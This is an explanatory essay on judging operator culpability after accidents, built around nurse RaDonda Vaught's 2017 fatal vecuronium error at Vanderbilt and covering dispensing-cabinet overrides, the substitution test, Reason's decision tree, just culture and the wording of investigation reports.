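When an operator bypasses a safety check and somebody gets hurt, the broken rule is much weaker evidence of the operator's fault if colleagues break the same rule every day. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, bypassed a safeguard on a computerized medicine cabinet, took out the wrong drug and gave it to a patient, who died. Prosecutors called the bypass reckless, while Vaught said it was part of the job.

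### How a dispensing cabinet works

Almost every US hospital keeps drugs in automated dispensing cabinets, according to KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*. Normally a doctor enters an order, a pharmacist verifies it, and the drug then appears at the cabinet on the patient's list, called a profile. The nurse chooses from this list, which contains only drugs ordered for the patient.

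In an emergency, there may be no time to wait for a pharmacist to verify an order. An override lets a nurse search a much larger stock by name and take a drug before that check. Each hospital decides which drugs are available this way. The nurse types the first letters of the name, and each further letter narrows the results. Vanderbilt's cabinet, an AcuDose, could show results after a single letter.

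Many hospitals have one more automatic check at the bedside. The nurse scans a bar code on the drug and another on the patient's wristband, and the computer compares the drug with the order. This can catch a wrong drug no matter how the nurse obtained it.

### From the order to the emergency call

Charlene Murphey, 75, entered the hospital on December 24 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was improving and went to the radiology department for a scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so her doctor ordered Versed, a brand name for the sedative midazolam.

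A technician asked Murphey's nurse to send someone, because the radiology nurse was uncomfortable giving the drug and the patient would need monitoring. Murphey's nurse was covering for a colleague and sent Vaught, who was helping across the unit that day. Vaught was also training a new nurse and had been on her way to a task in the emergency department.

The times below come from the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare.

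| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:47 p.m. | The doctor's orders for Versed entered the system |
| 2:49 p.m. | A pharmacist verified them |
| 2:59 p.m. | Vaught used the override and took out vecuronium |
| Soon after | She injected it in radiology and left |
| 3:29 p.m. | Staff called the emergency team |

Vaught first typed "VE" under Murphey's profile and found nothing, because the cabinet searched generic names by default and Versed's generic name starts with M. She switched to override, typed "VE" again and chose the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders.

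Vecuronium comes as a powder, while Versed is a liquid. Vaught turned the vial over to read the mixing directions on the back but did not read the name on the front. The cap was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". She mixed the drug, told Murphey it would help her relax, injected it, and went to the emergency department.

A technician looked in on Murphey through a camera, saw that her eyes were closed and assumed she was resting. The picture was too poor to show that her chest wasn't moving. After 25 to 30 minutes, a worker who had come to move her found her unresponsive. The emergency team restored her heartbeat, but she had severe brain damage and died early the next morning.

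### Two accounts of the same error

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that collects reports of drug errors, analyzed the case from the federal inspection in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*. This analysis and the inspection report contain enough detail to write an individual account and a system account side by side.

| Step | What Vaught did | What the hospital or manufacturer had set up |
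|---|---|---|
| Search | Typed two letters and took the first result | A cabinet that accepted two letters and ignored brand names unless the user changed a setting |
| Override | Used it when the patient was not in an emergency | A paralyzing drug available by override, with no special precautions |
| Preparation | Did not read the drug's name or notice that it should have been a liquid | A cap warning of a kind that other staff had overlooked or misunderstood before |
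| Injection | Gave the drug without checking it against the order | No bar-code scanning in radiology, where the hospital had yet to introduce it |
| Afterward | Left without checking Murphey's breathing | A drug policy that did not specify how or how often to monitor patients |

Each column explains the death, since changing almost any entry could have prevented it. The individual account has the more basic failures, since a nurse can read a label without a better cabinet. The system account is more useful for preventing future deaths. ISMP had seen many of the same weaknesses at other hospitals and called accidental use of these drugs on patients not on a ventilator "all-too-common".

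Prosecutors later stressed how many warnings Vaught had missed, but the misses were related. Once she believed she was holding Versed, she had less reason to look closely at anything that followed. If a nurse missed any one warning one time in ten and the misses were unrelated, she would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 times, which would suggest extraordinary carelessness. The override triggered the red box, which did not identify the drug as dangerous, so it was also a weak signal. None of this excuses Vaught for not reading the name, a check meant to catch this kind of mistaken belief.

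### What Vanderbilt reported

When a colleague noticed the label on the used vial, Vaught immediately told Murphey's doctors that she had made the mistake. The hospital also told the family about the error, but it was much less open with the authorities.

KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Vanderbilt did not notify state or federal regulators of the error, though the law required it to, and told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes. The evening before she died, a doctor had written in her chart that an incorrect medication might have contributed to her collapse. Vanderbilt fired Vaught in January 2018 and reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death publicly. Regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip.

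Federal inspectors arrived unannounced on October 31, 2018. They faulted the nursing care but also found that the hospital had not thoroughly analyzed all the causes and still lacked enough safeguards on overrides for dangerous drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error* gives December 9 as the deadline for correcting the problems. CMS accepted Vanderbilt's correction plan on November 29, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018).

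One hospital official told the inspectors that staff had looked for a fault in the cabinet, but that in the end "there were so many things the nurse did". The search was sensible but could not reveal a problem in a cabinet that was working as designed. Vanderbilt did look beyond the nurse's actions, and by March 2018 it had removed vecuronium from the override list. It kept a similar drug, rocuronium, available because doctors might need it immediately in an emergency. It did not require staff to search for all such drugs by typing "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", until after the inspection.

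The hospital's silence also damaged the evidence. Murphey's first death certificate listed a brain hemorrhage and cardiac arrest as the cause. A year later, without an autopsy, the medical examiner issued a new one that named vecuronium. Nobody could establish the dose. Vaught had mixed the drug using a saline syringe, so both of her syringes had saline labels. Afterward, one held 8 milliliters and the other 1.5. If she dissolved the whole 10-milligram vial in 10 milliliters, she injected about 2 milligrams or about 8.5, depending on which syringe held the drug.

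### How often nurses used the override

Vaught told the state nursing board that overriding was "part of our practice every day" and that nurses couldn't get a bag of fluids without it. She said that a new electronic records system was causing long delays at the cabinets and that Vanderbilt had told nurses to use overrides to get around the delays. Becker's Hospital Review, citing NPR, reports that by her count, caring for Murphey had taken at least 20 overrides in three days.

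She had an interest in describing the practice as normal, but other witnesses supported her. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse whom the prosecution called, testified that all the hospital's nurses had delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them. The unit's nurse educator, Leanna Craft, testified that overrides were common, according to Advisory Board (2022). But the hospital's medication safety officer, Terry Bosen, testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before the error. Both accounts could be true, because nurses may have kept using overrides out of habit after the delays ended.

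Vanderbilt has never confirmed or denied that overrides were widespread. Its cabinets recorded each withdrawal and whether the nurse had used an override, so it could have settled the question by counting the overrides. No such count appeared in the testimony or in the published parts of the inspection.

An investigator in a similar case should first ask for that count for a period when nothing went wrong. A single percentage for the whole unit would not be enough, as a hypothetical month shows.

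| What nurses meant to take | Withdrawals | By override | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids and routine drugs | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Sedatives | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Paralyzing drugs | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| All drugs | 4,520 | 1,038 | 23% |

The overall rate makes an override look ordinary. The rate for paralyzing drugs is much higher, but that is reasonable if nearly all of those withdrawals were for emergencies. Vaught meant to take a sedative, so the second row is the fairest comparison, and in this example few of her colleagues would have overridden the cabinet for one. If the real figure for sedatives had been 25 percent, an investigator could learn very little about her from the override. The cabinet records the drug a nurse took, not the one the nurse meant to take, so the investigator has to match withdrawals with doctors' orders to produce such a table.

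Investigators then need to find out why people break the rule. The delays may explain the habit at Vanderbilt, but they probably don't explain this override, because a pharmacist had verified the order ten minutes earlier. The search failed because Vaught had typed a brand name. The habit may still have affected how she responded to the failed search. A nurse who has spent weeks at a slow cabinet learns that a missing drug usually means a delay and that an override solves it, so she is less likely to wonder whether she searched for the wrong name. Investigators could test this by asking other nurses on the unit what they do when a drug doesn't appear, preferably without mentioning the death.

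Investigators should also ask which managers knew about the overrides. If supervisors told nurses to use overrides, as Vaught said, using one was closer to following instructions than to breaking a rule. Vanderbilt's correction plan says a medication safety officer would "continue" to review override reports, which suggests that somebody was already receiving them in 2018. Investigators would want the reports from the weeks before Murphey's death and any emails about them. If a hospital follows ISMP's advice to check overrides daily and review monthly totals by drug, user and location, its managers can't easily claim that they didn't know about a common workaround.

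Evidence that colleagues used overrides is a limited defense, because it does not show that they also gave drugs without reading the label or left a patient alone after injecting a sedative. Each departure from good practice needs its own comparison, and there was no published evidence that leaving labels unread was normal at Vanderbilt. A common practice is also not necessarily safe. A high rate may mean that the rule is unworkable or that a whole unit has become careless, and telling which requires looking at the work itself. The counts can inform, but not replace, a later judgment about whether a comparable nurse would have done the same.

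### The trial and the nursing license

In February 2019 a grand jury indicted Vaught for reckless homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. At the trial in March 2022, prosecutors based the homicide charge partly on the override. They argued that she had ignored her training and repeated warnings, then abandoned her patient. One prosecutor said she was worse than a drunk driver because it was as if she had been driving with her eyes closed.

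They also used her own words. Vaught had told an investigator, "I shouldn't have overridden, because it wasn't an emergency" (Loller, 2022, *Homicide trial for ex-nurse's medication error goes to jury*). Operators' expressions of guilt are weak evidence of fault, but other evidence supports her statement that it wasn't an emergency. Murphey was calm enough to wait, and ISMP recommends overrides only when a delay would seriously harm a patient.

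Vaught's lawyer, Peter Strianse, called her a scapegoat for the hospital's problems and argued that an honest mistake is not a crime. He said she couldn't have recklessly disregarded the warnings if she believed she had the right drug. He also disputed the cause of death. The medical examiner had conceded that a small dose might not have been lethal, and a Vanderbilt neurologist thought the brain injury alone might have killed Murphey.

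A state investigator, Ramona Smith, testified that the Tennessee Department of Health believed Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility". But Smith had investigated only Vaught's error, not the hospital's actions. The department did not discipline Vanderbilt, because its lawyer said that discipline would require gross negligence. ISMP later complained that the prosecution had ignored the system's failures and that the defense had not fully explained them to the jury.

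On March 25, 2022, the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of gross neglect and the lesser charge of criminally negligent homicide, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022). The mixed verdict fits Strianse's argument about recklessness, although jurors may have had other reasons. The neglect charge concerned her failure to monitor Murphey, so the evidence about overrides was no defense to that charge.

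Vaught faced up to eight years in prison. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that in May the judge instead gave her three years of probation, and that her conviction would be removed from her record if she completed it. The probation should have ended in 2025, but news coverage does not show whether the court has cleared her record.

The Department of Health first closed the complaint against her without action, then reopened it, and the nursing board revoked her license in July 2021. She appealed, partly on the basis of a letter Bosen had written to the sentencing judge. Medical Brief's *Ex-US nurse convicted of negligent homicide fails to get licence back* reports that Bosen urged the judge to consider that flaws in the hospital's dispensing system had contributed to the death. That doesn't necessarily contradict Bosen's trial testimony,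 since a cabinet can still have a poor search function after its technical problems are over.

On March 20, 2025, the Tennessee Court of Appeals upheld the revocation in *Radonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing*. It also upheld the refusal to send the case back to the board to consider the letter, and held that Vaught had waited too long to argue that the first decision should have ended the matter. The ruling concerned the board's process and the evidence before it, so it did not decide how much blame belonged to the hospital.

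### Changes to the law and the cabinets

Nursing and hospital groups warned that the prosecution would make staff hide their mistakes. The American Hospital Association said that criminal cases would discourage caregivers from coming forward (AHA, 2022). This is plausible, particularly because prosecutors had used Vaught's admissions against her, but it was only a prediction. Theresa Collins, a nurse who had followed the trial, said she would stop using overrides for anything beyond basic saline, even if that delayed patients' care. A conviction meant to punish carelessness could therefore make nurses hesitate in the emergencies that overrides are meant for.

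Kentucky's legislature responded in 2024 by unanimously passing a law that gives health workers immunity for mistakes on the job, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary tale* (2026). Vaught's jury found gross neglect, so how much such a law would help someone in her position depends on how it treats extreme carelessness. An employer could still fire a nurse who is immune from prosecution. Matthew Garvey, a nursing consultant who went to law school because of the case and plans to defend other nurses, says he would have fired Vaught too.

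Vaught now farms and gives talks about the error to hospitals and safety specialists. In 2025 she gave more than 20, for $5,000 to $10,000 each. The fees give her a reason to keep telling the story, so investigators should check her account of the causes against the records, as they would with a company's.

Despite the publicity, the cabinets have changed slowly. ISMP asked manufacturers to require five letters for a search, because few cabinets hold two drugs that share their first five. Three would have separated Versed from vecuronium. Omnicell, one of the two main manufacturers, added a five-letter search in 2020 but left it off by default. The other, BD, raised its default to three letters in 2019 and planned to raise it to five in 2022. By then, KFF Health News had found seven more mix-ups or near misses since Vaught's arrest in which staff had typed three letters or fewer. One involved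 the same two drugs. When *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets* appeared in Becker's Hospital Review, hospitals still had to opt in to five-letter searches on both companies' cabinets. ISMP now calls the five-letter minimum an interim measure.

Requiring more letters would have kept vecuronium off Vaught's screen, but it would not have helped her find Versed. For that, the cabinet would have had to search brand and generic names together, which ISMP also recommends. Having to type more letters also causes delays when people can't spell a drug's name. Ballad Health, a hospital chain in Tennessee and Virginia, had to post the spelling of tranexamic acid, which staff need quickly to control bleeding. Michelle Lehner, a nurse near Atlanta, spent almost 20 minutes looking for an anti-inflammatory drug called Solu-Medrol because she had left out the hyphen. She finally took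 it from an old cart that her hospital kept for power outages, a workaround that would not appear in a count of overrides.

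## Deciding whether the operator was culpable

To decide whether RaDonda Vaught deserved punishment, someone has to compare what she did with what a similar nurse would have done in her place, and judge how much the difference matters. Other nurses at Vanderbilt may have used overrides every day, but that alone doesn't settle the question. Safety specialists have developed tests for judging culpability, and the results sometimes differ from what a court would decide.

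### The substitution test

Neil Johnston, an airline pilot and human factors researcher, proposed imagining the operator replaced by someone from the same line of work with comparable qualifications and experience. The investigator then asks whether the replacement would be likely to behave any differently, given "how events unfolded and were perceived by those involved in real time" (quoted in Reason, 1997, *Engineering a Safety Culture*). If the answer is "probably not", Johnston wrote, blame serves only "to obscure systemic deficiencies and to blame one of the victims". The replacement has only the readings, alarms and training that the real operator had, so the investigator needs to reconstruct those first.

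James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, proposed also asking the operator's colleagues whether they could be sure that they would not have done the same thing or something similar. If they couldn't, he considered blame inappropriate.

Reason's version of the substitution test is much easier to pass than Johnston's. Suppose three in ten comparable operators would make a certain error. A replacement would probably have behaved differently, so the operator fails Johnston's test. But hardly any of the ten could be sure of avoiding the error, so the operator passes Reason's. Two investigators could therefore agree on every fact, both apply the substitution test, and reach opposite conclusions. A report that relies on the test should give the exact question and the estimated error rate.

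### Reason's decision tree

Reason made the substitution test one step in a decision tree for judging unsafe acts. An accident may involve several such acts, and the investigator goes through the questions separately for each one:

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, it may be sabotage, which is usually a matter for the police.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorized drug? If so, a medical reason for taking it reduces the blame.
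3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the act may have been reckless. If not, the system induced the violation.
4. Does the act pass the substitution test? If it fails, the investigator looks for problems with training, selection or experience. If there are any, the system induced the error. If there are none, the person may have been negligent.
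5. If the act passes, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests a need for training or a different job.

Reason illustrates the drug question with a Boeing 747 copilot who misheard an instruction while descending toward Nairobi in 1975. He set the autopilot to level off about 300 feet below the airfield, and the crew saw the ground just in time. He had been treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorized drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason considers taking the drugs wrong, but less blameworthy than drinking.

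The training question matters for people like the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. A properly trained technician would not have wired the signals that way, so he fails the substitution test. But he had largely taught himself, without adequate supervision, so Reason attributes the error to the system.

Reason thought that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts were blameless. He based this on experience and gave no data. Cromie, in *Just Culture's shifting “line in the sand”*, reproduces a version of the tree for aircraft maintenance with "90%" and "10%" marked on the diagram, which makes the estimate look more official. An investigator shouldn't start from this figure or from the claim that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes.

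### Error, at-risk behavior and recklessness

A just culture is a policy of treating honest error, risky habits and reckless conduct differently. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, helped bring the idea into health care. His *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001) used four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. By the time of PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he had settled on three. The responses in the table come from ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*.

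| Class | What it means | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | The person didn't mean to do it | Drifting over the speed limit without noticing | Console the person and redesign the system |
| At-risk behavior | The person takes a shortcut without seeing the risk, or believes it is justified | Skipping an identity check on a familiar patient | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
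| Reckless behavior | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Performing surgery while drunk | Consider discipline |

An operator's conduct falls into the same class whatever the outcome. Marx contrasts this with a Texas hospital that gave nurses penalty points for medication errors, including 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could be fired. So a careful nurse could lose her job over a mistake that killed someone, while a drunk nurse who happened to harm nobody might only receive coaching.

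Someone can break a rule without being reckless. In one of Marx's scenarios, a phlebotomist draws blood early in the morning from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. To turn them off sooner, she labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although the rules require her to do it at the bedside. She accidentally labels another patient's tube too, and her patient later has a transfusion reaction. Reason's decision tree would lead to "possible reckless violation", since the rule was clear and workable. Marx decides she wasn't reckless, because she saw no serious risk in moving a few steps before labeling the tubes.

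Marx's approach has a practical advantage. He reports that at one US airline, more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation. If the airline had punished all of them, its mechanics would have had good reason to stop describing what they really did. But his approach makes the decision depend on what was in the operator's mind, which is hard to prove, and it can favor people who never stop to think about risk.

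### What courts mean by negligence

Recklessness has much the same meaning in law, and Marx took his definition from legal sources. The law and the safety tests differ on negligence. A person is negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable and prudent person would take, even if the danger never occurred to them. Reason's example is someone who points a gun at another person and pulls the trigger, sincerely believing it isn't loaded.

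An operator can pass the substitution test and still be negligent, because the test concerns what comparable people actually do, while negligence concerns what they ought to do. If 80 percent of nurses skip a check, a nurse who skips it passes the test, but a court can still find everyone who skips it careless. In *The T. J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugboats, a US appeals court held the owner liable for not having working radios that could have received a storm warning. It didn't matter that few other tug owners supplied them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

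In civil cases, courts use negligence mainly to decide who compensates the victim, so a hospital may owe a family money for an honest mistake that nobody deserves punishment for. Conversely, Marx describes a technologist who disliked her supervisor and forged a colleague's initials rather than ask the supervisor to double-check a unit of blood. This was reckless, but no patient could sue her for negligence because it was the right blood.

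Criminal negligence is harder to reconcile with a just culture. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, people can be guilty if they *should* have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Supporters say the threat of punishment gives people a reason to take care before they act. Critics reply that it can't deter someone who doesn't realize they are doing anything dangerous. Marx finds the critics more convincing where safety depends on people reporting their mistakes, and cites aviation's experience with reporting programs.

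The English judge Lord Denning was stricter still in *Alidair v. Taylor* (1978). He ruled that in some jobs a single lapse from the required standard is enough to justify dismissal, because the consequences could be so serious. Reason objects that every pilot will fall short at some point, so on this principle an airline could eventually fire all of them.

### Rules in aviation and the NHS

A 2014 European Union regulation on aviation incidents defines a just culture as one that does not punish people for actions "commensurate with their experience and training". This protection does not cover gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts. According to *European Union Regulations*, a web page about the rules, the exceptions include a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk". This is a much higher threshold than ordinary negligence.

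Older rules quoted by Reason used different criteria for punishment. The FAA waived penalties for pilots who reported an inadvertent violation within ten days, unless it involved an accident. British Airways said it would consider disciplining employees only for risks that "no reasonably prudent employee" with their training and experience would have taken. This rule is more lenient than Johnston's test because it protects an employee even if only a minority of prudent colleagues would have taken the same risk.

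England's National Health Service (NHS) once used a decision tree based on Reason's work. NHS England replaced the tree with *A just culture guide*, then replaced the guide with the *Being fair tool* in 2025. Managers may use the new tool only if a review of the whole system has begun to raise concerns about one person. They start with the substitution test, which asks whether peers *would* have acted in the same way. If so, they normally return to the system review. If not, they check the person's training and supervision, then whether there was a workable protocol. They consider recklessness or intent, health, and mitigating circumstances only after these checks.

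Reason's tree starts with questions about intent and drugs, so an investigator who follows it looks for misconduct first. In the NHS, most cases should end before anyone reaches those questions, although managers can continue if they still suspect recklessness. The NHS order is safer for honest staff, but a manager who is satisfied too early might never find out that someone was drunk.

Under the Vietnam Airlines guide, peers decide whether another person *could* have made the same error, which is an easier test to pass than the NHS's. If three in ten people make the error, the operator would probably pass the airline's test but fail the NHS's.

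### Running the test with evidence

Most people who apply the substitution test simply imagine the answer. An investigator can often do better.

In a simulator trial, comparable operators face the same situation without knowing what is coming. Johnson and Pritchett used one to find that 10 of 12 pilots would have reacted too late to the descent that preceded the Strasbourg crash. Logs of peers, such as counts of overrides or recordings of other safety drivers, show what colleagues did on ordinary days. The investigator can also ask a panel of peers to read a reconstruction that stops before the accident and write down what they would do next. Mixing in cases that ended harmlessly keeps the panel from assuming that every case ended badly.

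Panels are the cheapest method but also the weakest, because panelists may not do what they say they would. Panelists should at least not know the outcome. PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality* describes a survey in which employees of one health care organization judged the same behavior more harshly when it had caused harm.

Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 20 comparable operators fly the scenario and six make the same error. The best estimate of the error rate is 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 54 percent. Anywhere from an eighth to more than half of operators could make the error, so the trial doesn't settle Johnston's question. With 60 errors among 200 operators, the estimate would still be 30 percent, but the interval would narrow to about 24 to 37 percent.

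Even if none of the 20 makes the error, it may still be common enough that the operator in the accident was not unusually careless. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 20 people in a row getting it right is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. So the true rate could still be about 14 percent, and at that rate the crews of a fleet that met the same hazard 100 times a year would make the error about 14 times. Lowering this upper limit to 1 percent would take roughly 300 trials without an error.

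A small trial can be enough to show that most people would fail if nearly everyone in it fails. In Johnson and Pritchett's trial, ten of 12 participants failed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 52 to 98 percent, so even the low end is more than half.

The investigator should choose the peer group, define "the same error" and set the pass mark before seeing any results. The sample should exclude the operator in the accident, because the investigator already knows that this person made the error.

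### Vasquez, Vaught and the 737 MAX crews

Where Rafaela Vasquez falls on Reason's tree depends on what she was looking at, which is disputed. If she was watching a show on her own phone, as the NTSB concluded, she knowingly broke a workable rule, and the tree leads to "possible reckless violation". If she was reading work messages that Uber required her to monitor, as her lawyers said, Uber's instructions conflicted and the system induced the violation.

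There is little evidence about how other Uber operators behaved. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, but nobody can calculate a rate from that without knowing how many operators and hours it checked. An investigator with recordings of other operators would need to count glances away from the road separately from streaming a show.

Vaught's case involves several acts, and the test doesn't give the same result for all of them. Former colleagues testified that overrides were common, and ECRI lists overriding a cabinet outside an emergency as an example of at-risk behavior. Choosing vecuronium from the screen was a slip that other people have made. Reporters found seven similar mix-ups or near misses, which is enough to pass Reason's version of the test, but Johnston's version can't be applied without knowing how often such slips happen.

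Her failure to read the label is much harder to defend. ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse* argues that nothing excused it, and calls her conduct at-risk, reckless or both. "Reckless" seems wrong on the published evidence, because she apparently believed she was holding a sedative, and people can't consciously disregard a risk they don't see. A hospital could find out how unusual her mistakes were by giving nurses an order for Versed and a practice cabinet with the same search function, then counting how many chose the wrong drug and how many of those noticed before the injection.

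The jury may have viewed her state of mind similarly, since it acquitted her of reckless homicide. But it convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, which doesn't require awareness of the risk. According to For The Record (2019), ISMP opposed criminal charges and warned against judging her by the severity of the harm. People could agree about what Vaught was thinking and still disagree about whether to punish her.

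For the 737 MAX, the natural comparison is between the three crews who faced the same sensor failure. Two of the three crashed, but with so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about 9 to 99 percent, which is too wide to be of much use. The crews also weren't comparable, because the one that landed had a third pilot in the cockpit and the Ethiopian crew had warnings issued after the first crash. Boeing's simulator tests can't replace this comparison because they left out the stick shaker and the false readings.

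A fair test would put ordinary airline pilots through the complete failure. It would record separately how many trimmed fully before using the cutout switches and how many reduced thrust, since a crew might do one but not the other. Pilots now know about MCAS, so the test would need to disguise the failure or use pilots who hadn't studied the accidents.

### Objections to the test

Peers who know about the accident are as prone to hindsight bias as anyone else, and the experiment by Aiyer and colleagues suggests that a bad outcome affects people's guesses about what others would have done. Peers also have loyalties and rivalries. They are not necessarily lenient: Cromie's slides on discipline at an aviation maintenance company place operational staff on the more punitive side and managers on the less punitive side, though the slides give no sample sizes. These are reasons to rely on what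 peers do rather than what they say, and to withhold the outcome when asking their opinion.

People may also be franker when nobody has been hurt. In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) describes an anesthetist who reached into a drawer for a drug to reverse a patient's paralysis and instead gave more of the paralyzing drug. The two vials had the same yellow caps and labels. The patient was fine, and when the anesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and had never spoken up. If the patient had died, his colleagues would have had a strong reason to keep quiet.

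Dangerous behavior may also be common. Marx says that doctors on their rounds follow hand-washing standards only about half the time, which can look reckless to outsiders. ECRI's definition nearly rules out calling common behavior reckless, because it requires reckless people to know that others don't behave as they do. That is too narrow, because a nurse who has seen a shortcut almost kill someone and keeps taking it for convenience is disregarding a known risk, no matter how many colleagues do the same. An investigator should therefore establish separately how common the behavior was and what this operator knew about the danger. If the practice was common, punishing one person will do little to stop it, and managers have more to explain.

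The choice of peers can also decide the result. In Sarter and Woods' study of autopilots, most of the trainees but few of the experienced pilots entered a new target without activating the mode that would follow it. A pilot who made this error would easily pass the test if compared with trainees but fail it if compared with experienced pilots. The investigator should judge the individual against people with the same training and experience, but report the error rates for both groups, because a large gap raises the question of why the employer gave the job to someone who wasn't ready for it.

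Sidney Dekker's more basic objection is that people create culpability by choosing one way of describing what happened, so investigators can't discover it in the act itself. The questions in Reason's tree only lead to further judgments. Calling something a "violation" already assumes that the worker was wrong and the rule was right, and someone has to decide what counts as a "deficiency" in training. Definitions of negligence have the same problem, since words like "reasonable" and "prudent" leave open how careful a person has to be. Dekker thinks the important question is who gets to decide what counts as culpable.

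There is evidence that people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior in different places. Cromie found that the level of discipline people thought appropriate varied by site and region as well as by role. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis from Lund University, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect a common European understanding of where the line falls. *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial* (2022), European guidance for air traffic organizations, agrees with Dekker and advises these organizations to make arrangements about who decides what is acceptable.

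Dekker is right that no flowchart can remove judgment, but that doesn't make every judgment equally good. If six of 20 operators make an error in a simulator, a prosecutor and a union representative will both count six. They may still disagree about whether 30 percent is enough to excuse someone, and then it matters who decides. Dekker accepts that such judgments are possible and necessary, but he objects to guidance that hides them by claiming to draw a clear line.

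He also considers who might draw the line. Ordinary courts look impartial, but prosecutions can discourage reporting, and he cites a 50 percent drop in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. A prosecutor based in the aviation regulator would understand the work better, but might prosecute an operator to distract from the regulator's own poor oversight. A professional board also has the expertise, but may sacrifice one member to protect the profession's reputation.

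An employer has a similar conflict of interest when its own equipment, staffing or training may have contributed to the accident. It can reduce the conflict by agreeing on the members of a review panel before any accident happens, and by including working operators and at least one person from outside the organization. The panel should also have the power to request records of managers' decisions, because otherwise it can judge only the operator's conduct.

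## Writing findings and recommendations

An investigation report can mislead people even if every fact in it is correct, because most of them will read only a few sentences. The wording of those sentences affects whom they blame and what they think should change.

### How a sentence assigns blame

At an airport, a tug driver pushed one regional jet into the tail of another. A wing walker, a colleague who watches for obstacles, had signaled the driver to stop. The crew weren't wearing headsets because of nearby lightning. The NTSB said the probable cause was the two workers' lack of communication and the driver's "failure to properly monitor the wing walker". It listed the lightning as a contributing factor.

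The statement is accurate but not very useful. "Failure to monitor" leaves out what the driver was looking at instead. Citing the lightning gives investigators no one to address a recommendation to, and it leaves out the decision, by either the airline or the crew, to keep moving planes without headsets.

The passive voice can hide a design decision in the same way. "The alarm was disabled" leaves out who disabled it and why. But active verbs can also steer readers toward blame. *Language Bias in Accident Investigation*, a Lund University thesis on the US Forest Service's investigation guide, found that the guide's active verbs and descriptions of people as agents directed attention almost entirely to human causes. The problem is inconsistent use, so if investigators write that the worker pressed the button, they should also write that the manufacturer left out the sensor.

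### Causes and contributing factors

The ranking of causes matters as well as the wording. In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson each classified the causes in 114 major NTSB reports from 1996 to 2004. They worked separately, so the figures below for the 21 highway reports are ranges.

| Type of cause | Share of probable causes | Share of contributing factors |
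|---|---|---|
| Human error | 43–45% | 17–22% |
| Company | 16–24% | 27–30% |
| Regulation | 14–18% | 17–24% |
| Design | 2–8% | 27–33% |

Human error was therefore much more prominent among the probable causes, and design among the contributing factors. This may not be bias, because in both of the highway reports that Holloway and Johnson quote, the design problem was poor protection for bus passengers, which worsened their injuries but didn't cause the crash.

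Holloway and Johnson wrote the paper to refute the claim that investigators stop once they have found someone to blame. Across all 114 reports, organizations accounted for about half of the causes and individuals for just under a third. The claim has more support in aviation, where nine of the 30 reports cited individuals but no organization. The board usually reported organizational causes, but a reader who looked only at the probable cause could miss some of them.

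International rules don't require investigators to rank causes this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for air accident investigations in *Annex 13* (2024). It states that the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. It defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and contributing factors as those whose absence would have made it less likely or less severe. Identifying either does not imply fault. Investigators should list both immediate and "deeper systemic" causes or factors, and may put them under "causes", "contributing factors" or both.

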